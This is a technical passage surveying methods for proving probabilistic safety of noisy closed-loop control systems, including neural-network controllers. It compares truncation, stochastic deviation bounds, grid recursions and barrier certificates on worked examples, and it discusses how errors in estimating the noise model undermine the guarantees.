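A noisy trajectory is safe if its deviation from the noise-free trajectory is always smaller than the noise-free trajectory's distance from the unsafe set. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) uses this condition in a method called set erosion, which shrinks the safe set by r(t) at its boundary and checks, with any deterministic method, that the noise-free loop stays in what remains. If the check succeeds and the deviation stays below r(t) at every step up to T with probability at least 1 − δ, the noisy loop is safe over the horizon with at least that probability.

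A union bound over the steps is the simplest way to get such an r(t), and it replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(T/δ) in the deviation bound. This works well for the running example, where L = 0.5 and the noise-free state stays at 0.

| Bound on the failure probability | Limit 1 | Limit 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.135 |
| Stochastic deviation | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Exact distribution at each step | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

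All three rows use a union bound over the 50 steps. The deviation bound is 14 to 22 times as high as the value in the last row because it does not use the Gaussian shape of the noise.

When L = 1, a union bound over time is unnecessary. In their 2025 work on probabilistic tubes, Liu and colleagues multiply Φ(v(t)) by the factor by which it may still grow before step T. The product is a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. By Doob's inequality, the probability that such a process ever exceeds a threshold is at most its starting value divided by the threshold. The radius for the last step is therefore valid at all steps at once. Similarly, the radius for the random walk hardly changed when we considered the whole path. In one dimension, the radius at step 100 for the whole path is 39 with this method and 49 with the union bound.

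For other values of L, rescaling gives r(t) = Lᵗ⁻ᵀ·r(T), where r(T) is the radius for the last step alone. The radius in the 2025 paper's discrete-time theorem is L times this one, which is too small when L < 1. After one step from a common start, the stochastic deviation is ‖w(0)‖ for any L, but the printed radius would shrink to zero as L does. The error comes from how the proof rescales the noise, and the paper's separate theorem for contracting loops (L < 1) does not contain it.

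Even the correct formula is useless for strongly contracting loops over long horizons. In the running example, it makes the radius at step 1 about 2⁴⁹ times the radius at step 50. Contraction shrinks the effect of old disturbances on the deviation, so the noise at late steps dominates after rescaling. A threshold high enough for the late noise is far too high for the early steps.

To remedy this, the 2025 paper splits the horizon into short windows. The single-step bound limits the deviation at the start of each window. Within the window, the supermartingale bound limits the distance between the noisy trajectory and a new noise-free trajectory that starts from the noisy state at the start of the window. Because the loop contracts, the new noise-free trajectory gets no further from the original one during the window, so the paper can add the two radii. A union bound combines the failure probabilities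 of all the windows.

Adding a union bound over windows improves the result because the looseness it adds grows only with the logarithm of the number of windows, while the factor it removes is exponential in the horizon. In a continuous-time example with contraction rate 0.5, a horizon of 10 and windows of length 0.05, Liu and colleagues compare a factor of 148 for the unsplit bound with 3.3 for the split one. In discrete time, they find that single-step windows, which give the plain union bound over time, are best for L = 0.99. For L = 0.9999, the best window has 19 steps.

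### The experiments

Liu and colleagues (2024) first tested the single-step bound on a linear system with two state variables, x(t+1) = −0.93x(t) + w(t), where each noise component has variance 0.2. With δ = 0.001 and the constants they used, the bound gives a radius of 6.4 at step 15, compared with 26 from their truncation formula and an exact 99.9% radius of 4.3. All 5,000 simulated trajectories stayed within the radius of 6.4. Using ten million trajectories, they also confirmed that the squared radius grows linearly with ln(1/δ) and with the dimension.

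The set-erosion paper uses the example x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) + w(t), where x starts at 0 and the Gaussian noise w(t) has variance 0.001. For a risk budget of 0.001, its formula guarantees that |x| stays below 1.03 for 100 steps and below 1.13 for 200. Truncating the noise at each step would give bounds of 8.9 and 12.5. In three million simulated trajectories, the failure probability is close to the paper's bound once the safe interval is large enough for the guarantee to be useful.

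In a more realistic test, a unicycle, a wheeled vehicle with three state variables, must drive to a target among three round obstacles. Liu and colleagues set δ = 10⁻⁴, enlarged the obstacles by the largest radius of the deviation bound over the horizon, and used a verification tool to prove that the noise-free vehicle avoids the enlarged obstacles. None of 20,000 noisy runs hit an obstacle. This is consistent with the guarantee but cannot confirm it, because zero failures in 20,000 runs shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is larger than δ.

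The most practical result in the 2025 paper is for a chain of three masses joined by springs and dampers, where a predictive controller has to keep the masses apart while random forces act on them. With an earlier radius based on Markov's inequality, the eroded safe set was so small that the controller found no solution for any δ below 0.04. With the new radius, the controller worked at δ = 0.002, and all 3,000 simulated trajectories satisfied the constraints. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses the same kind of bound to plan motions that must meet timed requirements.

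None of these controllers is a neural network. The Lipschitz constants were estimated for the unicycle and, from simulations, for a fixed-wing aircraft in the 2024 reachability paper. Simulations may miss where the closed-loop dynamics change fastest, and the resulting radius would then be too small.

### The Lipschitz constant of a network loop

For a closed loop with a neural network, a good value of L can be hard to prove. In the two-neuron loop, for example, the plant x + u has slope 1 in the state, and the controller has slope −0.5. Adding the sizes of the two slopes ignores the fact that the control opposes the state, and gives L = 1.5. With this L, √Ψ(t) is about 57 million by step 50.

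If the analysis instead keeps the sign but lets the slope of each ReLU be anything from 0 to 1, the slope of the loop also ranges from 0 to 1. Then L = 1, and the bound on the failure probability is 0.74 for the limit of 1. Truncation with a loose enclosure of the ReLUs gave a slightly better bound of 0.62. To recover L = 0.5, the analysis must also use the fact that exactly one of the two neurons is active at any nonzero state.

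However, the same loose enclosure can give a smaller deviation bound. The proof compares the noisy state only with the noise-free trajectory, which stays at 0 in this example, so it requires only |F(x)| ≤ L|x|. The loose enclosure proves this with L = 0.75, which lowers the bound to 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. If the initial state is known and there are no other inputs, there is only one noise-free trajectory, so a tool can compute it in advance and search for the best constant around it.

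A Lipschitz constant L that holds only near the noise-free trajectory x̄(t) can also be enough. Suppose the Lipschitz condition holds in a tube of radius r(t) around x̄(t) at every step. Outside the tube, we can replace the loop by one that first moves the state to the nearest point in the tube. The modified loop satisfies the condition everywhere, relative to x̄(t), and its trajectories match the original ones until they first leave the tube. A bound for the whole path of the modified loop therefore carries over to the original. The analyst has to check L and r(t) together, since a larger tube may include states where the network is steeper.

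Set-based tools do something similar automatically, because they enclose the network over the current reachable set rather than the whole state space. They can also handle loops with jumps, such as a controller that switches between discrete actions or a robot whose foot hits the ground. No finite Lipschitz constant exists at a jump, so the deviation bound does not apply, but truncation still works if the tool can enclose both sides of the jump.

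### Round balls and the shape of the loop

The deviation bound also has a fixed shape. It limits a single length, so the enlarged set grows equally in all directions, even if the loop damps some of them strongly. The following linear loop, with independent standard normal noise in both components, makes the problem visible:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + x₂(t) + w₁(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + w₂(t).

The loop is stable, but a deviation in x₂ feeds into x₁, so one step can increase a vector's Euclidean length by a factor of 1.21. L is then above 1, and the radius grows exponentially with the number of steps. Using a weighted length that counts x₂ double reduces L to 0.81. The table shows the resulting limits on each component for a start at zero, 50 steps and a risk budget of 0.001.

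| Method | Limit on the size of x₁ | Limit on the size of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation bound, Euclidean length | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| Truncation to a box | 26.5 | 8.8 |
| Deviation bound, weighted length | 18.3 | 9.2 |
| Exact variances | 9.2 | 5.1 |

A box-based tool adapts to the closed-loop dynamics without tuning, and its bounds are thousands of times tighter than the unweighted deviation bound. With a suitable weighting, the deviation bound is clearly better than the box-based one for x₁ and slightly worse for x₂. Liu and colleagues (2024) note that their theorem extends to weighted lengths, and they use a weighted length for the aircraft.

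Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions*, go further and let both the weighting and the contraction rate change over time, for continuous-time systems. The ball becomes an ellipsoid whose shape can change with the closed-loop dynamics as the vehicle turns or accelerates. However, the noise enters the bound through the largest eigenvalue of the weighting matrix. A weighting that magnifies one direction therefore magnifies the assumed noise in every direction, so a very elongated ellipsoid loosens the bound.

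When the unsafe set lies in one direction, a ball also counts harmless deviations toward the excluded probability. For linear systems, Moussa and colleagues bound the state in a chosen direction h by √(2hᵀΣh·ln(1/δ)), where Σ is a matrix variance proxy. This formula does not include the dimension. With 100 independent components of unit variance and δ = 0.001, the state extends at most 3.7 in the chosen direction with probability 0.999, while the sub-Gaussian ball has radius 12.7. The directional bound doesn't apply directly to a nonlinear loop, because the proof of the ball bound depends on averaging over directions, which discards the information about direction.

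Fitting the shape closely at each step can even loosen the bound over many steps. In a 60-step example with three state variables and a random system matrix, Moussa and colleagues chose the valid matrix Σ with the smallest trace at every step, and the resulting bound grew substantially over the horizon. When they restricted Σ to multiples of the identity matrix, the bound grew much more slowly and provably converged.

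### Where truncation can win

Truncation can also give the tighter bound when there is little accumulation across steps to cancel, and over a one-step horizon there is none. In a one-dimensional loop with Gaussian noise, 50 steps and a risk budget of 0.001, truncation gives the narrower interval if L is below about 0.12, because it can use exact Gaussian quantiles instead of sub-Gaussian constants.

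The deviation bound above requires noise that is added after the plant and the network have acted, so it does not cover sensor noise, which passes through the network. Moussa and colleagues cite an extension to non-additive noise by Adu, Liu and Chen (2026). Truncation needs no new theory for sensor noise, because the truncated noise is one more bounded input to the reachability tool.

The deviation bound's most serious weakness is its reliance on independence between steps. Suppose a single gust lasts for the whole horizon, so that w(t) has the same value at every step. Each disturbance is still Gaussian, but the random walk now ends at 100 times the first disturbance and leaves [−35, 35] with probability 0.73 instead of 0.001. The truncated interval [−442, 442] is still valid because the union bound holds under any dependence.

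In the running example, a constant disturbance w drives the state towards 2w. The state passes the limit of 1 if |w| exceeds 0.5, which has probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. That is over two billion times the 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ calculated for independent noise, but still below the truncated bound of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. If gusts outlast a control step, the analyst can often restore independence by making the gust part of the state and driving it with independent noise at each step. This adds state variables to the loop, so the analyst must recompute L.

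## Integrating over the full distribution

The methods so far bound the noise, using either a truncation region for each disturbance or a radius for the total deviation. An analyst who knows the safe set can instead use the whole Gaussian to calculate how likely the noise is to carry the state out of that set. One way is to divide the safe set into cells and compute the probability of moving from each cell to every other. Another is to find a certificate, a function of the state whose expected value rises slowly enough to bound the failure probability.

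### Cells and a failure state

Take the running example with the limit of 1 and divide [−1, 1] into 20 cells of width 0.1. Everything outside becomes a single failure state, which the system can enter but never leave. For each cell, a verification tool bounds the controller's output, and this gives a range for m, the next state without noise. The probability of landing in a target cell [a, b] is then

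½·[erf((b − m)/(σ√2)) − erf((a − m)/(σ√2))].

From the cell [0.4, 0.5], the controller puts m between 0.2 and 0.25. The probability of landing in [0.2, 0.3] is therefore between 0.341 and 0.383, and the probability of failing in this step is between 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The calculation includes every noise value, because the far tails count towards the failure state. Software should compute such small tails with the complementary error function, since subtracting two numbers close to 1 would lose most of the digits.

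The same formula works in n dimensions if the cells have the right orientation. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, transform the state so that the noise components are independent with unit variance, and align the cells with the new axes. The probability of reaching a cell is then a product of n differences of error functions.

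A backward recursion turns these one-step probabilities into a bound for the whole horizon. Let v(s, i) be an upper bound on the probability of failing within s steps from anywhere in cell i. It starts at v(0, i) = 0, and

v(s+1, i) = max over x in cell i of [P(x → failure) + Σⱼ P(x → cell j)·v(s, j)].

After T rounds, the value for the starting cell bounds the failure probability. This requires no union bound over time, because a run that has failed stays in the failure state and counts only once.

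The maximum makes the bound pessimistic because at every step the recursion may use the worst point in the cell instead of the actual state. In the running example, each substitution moves the state by at most one cell width, and the loop halves its effect at every later step. The total shift is therefore at most one cell width, so the bound is no larger than the probability that the true state comes within one cell width of the limit. With the limit of 0.6, the bound is at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ for 12 cells and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for 120 cells. The true value is about 10⁻⁵, and truncation gave 0.135.

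The grid also works with crude bounds on the network. Bounding the controller separately from the plant only doubles the largest total shift, to two cell widths. Without the grid, the same approach made the reachable interval grow to [−58, 58] in ten steps, because the tool applied one bound to the entire interval, and a wider interval made the next bound worse. Grid cells stay the same size, so halving their width makes up for the cruder bound.

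### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Finding the exact maximum in the recursion can be hard, so a tool may bound each transition probability separately. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this for a robot with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a ReLU controller. For each pair of cells, a solver uses an encoding of every neuron in the controller to check whether any state in the source cell could reach the target cell with probability q or more. A binary search finds the smallest q that the solver can rule out.

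These upper bounds are individually valid but can't all be reached at once. In the running example with cells of width 0.1, the largest probabilities of moving from [0.4, 0.5] to each possible target add up to 1.19, because different targets are most likely from different points in the cell. If the recursion used these bounds directly, a factor of 1.19 at each of 50 steps would compound to about 6,000.

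Sun and colleagues reduce the excess by merging target cells that are far apart. No single state can be likely to reach both, so the bound for the merged target is much smaller than the sum of the two bounds. Mazouz and colleagues instead require the probabilities from each cell to add up to 1 and then look for the worst combination within the individual limits.

Sun and colleagues define their probability as the chance that the robot is unsafe at step k. To cover the whole trajectory, the recursion has to keep the value of every unsafe cell at 1 in each round. It also needs a failure state for noise that carries the robot beyond the outermost cells.

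### Collision avoidance on a grid

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues applied the grid approach to neural networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The networks take four continuous inputs: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the two vertical speeds, and the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Each possible previous advisory has its own network. A failure is a near mid-air collision, meaning the aircraft are also within 100 feet of each other vertically when that time runs out.

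As in Julian and Kochenderfer's grid method, a verification tool lists the possible advisories for each cell, and the recursion uses the worst of them. To limit the number of cells, Katz and colleagues start with one large cell and split it wherever the network could give more than one advisory. During the recursion, they also split a cell if the same outcome could lead from it to cells with very different collision probabilities.

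In a simplified test with the other aircraft descending at 90 feet per second, a grid of 340,000 cells refined only around the network's decision boundaries gave a useless bound of 1.0. Splitting cells by collision probability reduced the bound to 0.0305 with 8.9 million cells. Further splitting where the possible advisories had different risks reduced it to 0.0268 with 12 million cells. A uniform grid at the finest resolution would have needed 236 million cells.

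The computation for the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. It proved that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from every state in the model, starting 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Simulations and a similar calculation on the lookup table that the networks imitate gave slightly lower probabilities, so the bound seems fairly tight for this model.

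However, instead of Gaussian noise, the model gives each aircraft one of three possible accelerations at each one-second step, and none exceeds half of gravitational acceleration. This bounds the disturbance before the analysis begins, so the guarantee doesn't cover stronger gusts. If the accelerations were Gaussian, integrals like those above would replace the few outcomes, and every cell would have some probability of leading to every other.

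In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) include additive Gaussian noise. They learn a neural network model of the plant and work backwards from a goal region to find a lower bound on the probability of reaching it safely. Choosing the controller to maximise this bound, instead of learning it purely from data, more than tripled the average guaranteed probability on their hardest benchmark.

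### A bound from one function

A certificate gives a bound for the whole horizon from conditions on a single step. Suppose V is a function of the state that is never negative and is at least γ at every unsafe state. Suppose also that, from every safe state x,

E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ V(x) + β.

Now imagine stopping each run when it first becomes unsafe. The expected value of V rises by at most β per step before stopping and does not change afterwards, so after T steps it is at most V(x(0)) + βT. Every run that has failed has stopped at a state where V is at least γ. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value divided by γ:

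P(failure within the horizon) ≤ (V(x(0)) + βT)/γ.

The proof allows noise of any size as long as the expected value is finite. For example, *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) explicitly considers noise with unbounded support.

The simplest choice for the running example is V(x) = x². The next state is 0.5x + w, so the expected value of V after one step is 0.25x² + 0.01. The expected increase is largest at x = 0, which gives β = 0.01. With V(0) = 0 and γ = 1 for the limit of 1, the bound is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. This is much looser than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ from truncation.

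An exponential function does far better. For Gaussian w and any number a below 1/(2σ²), a standard integral gives

E[exp(a(m + w)²)] = (1 − 2aσ²)^(−1/2) · exp(am²/(1 − 2aσ²)).

With a = 30, the quantity 1 − 2aσ² is 0.4. Since m = 0.5x, the expected value of V(x) = exp(30x²) after one step is 1.581·exp(18.75x²). The increase, 1.581·exp(18.75x²) − exp(30x²), is largest at x = 0, because the second term grows faster from there on. This gives β = 0.581. With V(0) = 1 and γ = e³⁰ ≈ 1.07 × 10¹³, the bound is

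(1 + 50 × 0.581)/e³⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹².

This is ten million times lower than the truncated bound. The same β is valid for any sub-Gaussian noise with variance proxy 0.01, because the expression for the expected value is then an upper bound. But the noise must have this distribution at every step regardless of what happened before, so the bound would not hold for a single gust that lasts the whole horizon.

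### Why the choice of function matters

The certificate's usefulness depends on how small V is at typical states compared with unsafe ones. The loop routinely visits x = 0.1, where x² is already 1% of its value at the limit. With V = x², the certificate therefore counts ordinary noise as a small part of a failure at every step. With V = exp(30x²), the value at the same state is about 10⁻¹³ of the value at the limit.

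The table gives the bounds from several functions for both limits.

| Function V(x) | Limit 1 | Limit 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.5 | no bound below 1 |
| x⁴ | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| x¹² | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ |
| exp(30x²) | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Based on the expected time to failure | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| For comparison: truncation | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.135 |

The expected value of a polynomial depends on the noise only through its moments. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) uses this to write the expected value as a polynomial in the state, with the moments in its coefficients, so there is no integral to truncate. However, a low-degree polynomial bounds the tails loosely. For the limit of 1, x¹⁰ gives a bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, and getting a tighter bound than truncation gives requires x¹². The method also needs polynomial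 dynamics, and a ReLU network isn't polynomial.

Making the function steeper lowers the bound only up to a point. For a limit of 1, raising a from 30 to 35 lowers the bound to 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. But at a = 37.5, the expected increase near the limit is as large as γ, and the bound exceeds 1. For a ≥ 50, the expected value is infinite, because exp(ax²) grows at least as fast as the Gaussian density falls.

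The last certificate in the table is V(x) = 1 − M(x)/M(0), where M(x) is the expected number of steps before the system fails from state x, with M(x) = 0 at unsafe states. V(x) is therefore 0 at the start and 1 at every unsafe state. Each step from a safe state reduces M by exactly 1 on average, so β = 1/M(0) and the bound is T/M(0). For the limit of 0.6, M(0) is about 4.9 million steps. The bound is then 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, which shows that a single function can give a bound almost equal to the true failure probability. For a realistic closed loop, M(x) is unknown, but one can try to approximate this certificate with a flexible family of functions.

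### Piecewise certificates

In *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) use a function V that is constant on each cell and equal to 1 outside the safe set, so its expected value is a sum of the cell values weighted by transition probabilities, plus the probability of leaving the safe set. They choose the cell values with a linear program that finds the lowest bound under the worst transition probabilities within their limits. They prove that, as the cells shrink, the result becomes at least as good as the best any continuous function could give.

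The paper's opening example uses the dynamics of the running example in two dimensions, with Gaussian noise, ten steps and a non-convex safe set. A polynomial of degree 30 took 197 seconds to compute and guaranteed safety with a probability of only 0.075. A neural network certificate and the piecewise constant function both guaranteed 0.93, but the network took an hour and the piecewise constant function took 69 seconds. The system and its noise were the same each time, so the polynomial's poor result is not evidence about the controller's safety.

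A piecewise certificate needs the same transition probabilities as the grid recursion. The recursion computes a new set of cell values for every number of remaining steps, while the certificate uses one set for all steps, which adds the term βT to its bound.

Mazouz and colleagues (2025) extend the method to choosing the controller. They bound the error-function formula for each transition above and below by linear functions of the state and the control. A single linear program then chooses a value of V and a control action for every cell. The controller applies one fixed action throughout each cell, so it is not a neural network. To certify an existing network, the analyst would instead use the range of its outputs on each cell.

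They also note that setting β = 0 extends the guarantee to an infinite horizon. With Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, this extension is sound but uninformative, because the probability of staying safe forever is zero. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, point out that such a system may still have a positive probability of reaching a target before it leaves the safe set.

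### Where truncation returns

Software usually has to approximate the expected value of V numerically when V or the controller is a neural network. A common method divides the noise range into intervals, multiplies the probability of each interval by the largest value of V that noise in that interval can produce, and adds up the results. The two outermost intervals extend to infinity. If V grows without limit, its largest value there is infinite, so implementers may be tempted to leave those intervals out.

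Truncating the noise when computing the expected value would make the certificate unsound. For V = exp(30x²) at x = 0, truncating at three standard deviations excludes 0.27% of the probability but 5.8% of the expected value, because V is largest at the least likely noise values. The calculated β would be 0.49 instead of 0.58.

The remedy is to cap V at γ, which leaves all the conditions of the certificate intact. If the integration omits noise with probability δ, the missing part of the expected value is now at most γδ. Adding it to β gives

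P(failure within the horizon) ≤ (V(x(0)) + βT)/γ + Tδ,

where β comes from the truncated integral. The extra term is exactly the sum of tail masses from the union-bound argument. With a cut at five standard deviations, it is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, and the advantage of the exponential certificate disappears.

The analyst can truncate the noise much farther from the mean in a numerical integral, where doing so only adds a few intervals, than in set-based reachability, where it enlarges the reachable set until it meets the unsafe set. Truncating at 7.65 standard deviations makes the extra term for the excluded probability about 10⁻¹², which is less than the certificate's bound of 2.8 × 10⁻¹². Better still, the analyst can keep the two infinite intervals and set V to its maximum, γ, on each, which gives a sound bound without a separate term.

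### Neural supermartingales and the bounded state space

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network V whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches a target set. If such a V exists, the system reaches the target with probability 1. The paper checks this decrease at the points of a fine grid and uses Lipschitz constants to extend the result to the states in between.

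The expected-value calculation allows unbounded noise. If the noise components are independent, each can be written as a function of a uniform variable between 0 and 1 (the probability integral transform). The software then divides this finite range into cells, although the outermost cells still correspond to infinitely long noise intervals.

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states. The method requires that the noise distribution "either has bounded support or is a product of independent univariate distributions". A Gaussian with independent components meets the second condition.

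The assumption about the states excludes additive Gaussian noise. Both papers require the state space to be compact (closed and bounded) and define the dynamics as a map from that space into itself, so the next state must remain in the space for every possible disturbance. Cao and colleagues describe this as assuming a robust invariant set. The running example has no such set under Gaussian noise. Lechner and colleagues also require that no disturbance can make the system leave the target set.

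The experiments satisfy these assumptions more easily because their noise is bounded wherever the papers specify its shape. Both papers add triangular noise to a two-dimensional linear system with limited control, and the 2021 paper also adds it to an inverted pendulum. Žikelić and colleagues prove that, over an unlimited time horizon, their learned controllers reach the target safely with probability at least 93.3% for the linear system, 92.1% for the pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task.

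One of the theorems also bounds the noise by assuming that no single step moves the state by more than a constant c. The probability of not having reached the target after t steps then falls exponentially with t. A compact state space already guarantees this bound, because no two of its points are further apart than its diameter. The essential restriction is therefore that the state cannot leave the space.

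A safety analysis can restore the Gaussian tails by using a box as the state space and counting its whole boundary as unsafe. Whenever the noise would take the state outside the box, the modified system moves it to the nearest point of the box. This adjustment cannot increase the distance between two states, so it does not worsen the Lipschitz constants. The modified system's runs match the original ones until the first exit, when the modified system reaches an unsafe point instead. A proof that the modified system avoids unsafe states with some probability therefore also holds for the original system, and it counts every disturbance that would take the state outside the box as a failure.

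### What the methods cost

The computation a grid requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 20 cells per variable, a system with six variables has 64 million cells and one with twelve has 4 × 10¹⁵. By comparison, CORA took about 33 seconds on the noise-free quadrotor, which has twelve variables, and truncated noise would enter that computation as a bounded disturbance.

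In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) describes certificates as a way to avoid building a finite model, which shifts the difficulty to finding a suitable function. But many certificate methods still use grids, and the number of points that Lechner and colleagues have to check grows exponentially with the dimension. For piecewise certificates, the exact linear program takes time proportional to the sixth power of the number of cells. Mazouz and colleagues (2024) developed faster algorithms for the same problem, including one based on gradient descent, and applied them to systems with up to eight variables.

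The search for a certificate can also fail. Žikelić and colleagues tried to certify three briefly trained controllers without changing them and found no certificate for any. When the search could also adjust the controllers, it succeeded for two, with guaranteed probabilities of 96.7% and 80.9%. A failed search doesn't show that a controller is unsafe, because a different function or more computing time might have worked.

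Truncation can reduce the number of cells a grid needs. The analyst first runs a set-based tool with truncated noise, then places cells only in the region that the computed sets cover and treats everything outside as failure. In the running example with the limit of 1, truncating the noise at level 3 gives the region [−0.6, 0.6]. With cells of width 0.01, the grid needs 120 cells instead of 200 and gives an upper bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ on the failure probability. The union bound at the same truncation level is 0.135. The grid's bound is lower because it counts only runs that leave the region.

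## When the noise model is itself estimated

The bounds for the running example assume Gaussian noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of exactly 0.1. Engineers usually obtain such figures by fitting a normal distribution to recorded disturbances. A few hundred records are enough to estimate the centre of the distribution fairly well, but they contain almost no information about events five standard deviations from the mean, which determine the tail mass.

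### The shape of the tail

The table gives the probability that one disturbance lies at least k standard deviations from its mean. The second column is for Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance. This distribution resembles a normal distribution near the centre but has heavier tails. The last two columns give upper limits from the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, which covers every distribution with a single peak, and Chebyshev's inequality, which covers every distribution.

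| Level k | Gaussian | Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | Any single-peaked distribution | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.028 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.018 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.012 | 0.028 |

At level 5, the t distribution leaves 2,300 times as much probability outside the region as the Gaussian. Noise that is zero in 96% of steps and exactly five standard deviations in size in the rest attains Chebyshev's bound of 0.04. Widening the region helps much less when the tails are heavy. Going from level 5 to level 6 divides the Gaussian tail mass by 290 but the t distribution's by only 2.3. A region for the t distribution would have to extend nearly 25 standard deviations to leave 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ outside.

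In the running example, truncation at level 5 gives a failure bound of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ over 50 steps. That bound is false if the noise follows the t distribution. A single disturbance then exceeds 1 in size with probability 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. Because the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the next state passes the limit of 1 with at least that probability from any safe state. The failure probability over 50 steps is therefore at least 0.0025, more than 80 times the reported bound.

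Methods that use the whole Gaussian distribution have larger errors. The exponential certificate gave 2.8 × 10⁻¹² for the same problem, but it does not apply under the t distribution because the expected value of exp(30x²) is infinite. The stochastic-deviation bound does not apply either, because the noise is not sub-Gaussian. Truncation is easier to repair because its bound depends on the distribution only through the tail mass. The analyst can keep the reachable sets, replace the tail mass of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ with 0.0013, and report a sound bound of 0.066.

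An ordinary data set is rarely enough to tell which case applies. For example, 100 draws from the t distribution have an 88% chance of including none beyond five standard deviations.

### Errors in the standard deviation

Errors in the fitted parameters matter even if the noise is Gaussian. If the standard deviation is estimated 20% too low, truncating at a nominal 5 standard deviations actually truncates at 4, which multiplies the tail mass by 110. An error in the mean usually has a smaller effect. At the same nominal level, a shift of half a standard deviation multiplies the tail mass by six.

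The tail mass becomes more sensitive to errors in the estimated standard deviation as the truncation level increases. Underestimating the standard deviation by 1% raises the tail mass by about 10% at level 3 and 29% at level 5. With N independent Gaussian records, the typical relative error of the sample standard deviation is about 1/√(2N), which is 7% for 100 records and 1% for 5,000.

### Estimating the noise while the vehicle moves

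In *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances*, Rober, Mahesh and colleagues estimate the noise during operation of a small uncrewed boat with two thrusters and six state variables. At each time step, an optimiser looks for the recent states and disturbances that best fit the latest measurements. The mean and covariance of those disturbances become the noise model. The software truncates this distribution at γ standard deviations and computes reachable sets for the next few seconds.

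The theorem guarantees that these sets contain the boat's future states under three main assumptions. The noise must follow a normal distribution truncated at γ standard deviations, the estimates of its mean and covariance must be "accurate", and neither the mean nor the standard deviations may change faster than known limits. The theorem does not specify how accurate the estimates must be. The paper does not calculate a failure probability, so it does not account for the probability excluded by truncating at γ.

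The excluded probability can be large even if the estimates are perfect. The paper illustrates truncation with γ = 3, and one of its experiments computes 20 sets per prediction. With six noise components at each step and six more for the uncertain starting state, there are 126 variables to truncate, and the union bound on the excluded probability is 0.34.

The tests used thruster faults, which act more like a constant bias than Gaussian noise. When both simulated thrusters dropped to half their effectiveness, the reachable sets widened and then settled around the boat's slower motion. When only the right thruster failed, the sets overlapped the unsafe region, correctly indicating that the boat might veer off course. On the real boat, computing the 20 sets took about a millisecond.

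A sudden fault violates the assumption of slow change unless the assumed limits are as large as the fault. It also makes the estimate temporarily wrong, because some of the recent data come from before the fault. Mixing old and new data inflates the estimated standard deviation, which widens the region. Suppose a fraction p of the data comes from after the fault and ordinary noise is negligible. The new bias then lies √((1 − p)/p) estimated standard deviations from the estimated mean. With γ = 3, the region includes the new bias once p reaches 10%. Until then, the boat's certificate does not cover the actual disturbance.

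Mahesh, Paine and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis*, tested the method in more than 80 missions on the Charles River. They disturbed the boat by simulating thruster faults, deploying a sail to catch the wind and dragging a bucket behind it. They describe safety certification as showing that the boat has a low probability of leaving the safe region, but they use the same theorem and don't calculate this probability. To save time, their reachability model also leaves out the boat's collision-avoidance behaviour. The missions are good evidence that the sets adapt to large disturbances in real time, but they don't show how often the boat would leave the sets.

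### A bound that is correct at one state

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac and colleagues bound the fixed disturbance d(x) by fitting a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to measurements of it. At any single state x, the resulting interval contains d(x) with probability p.

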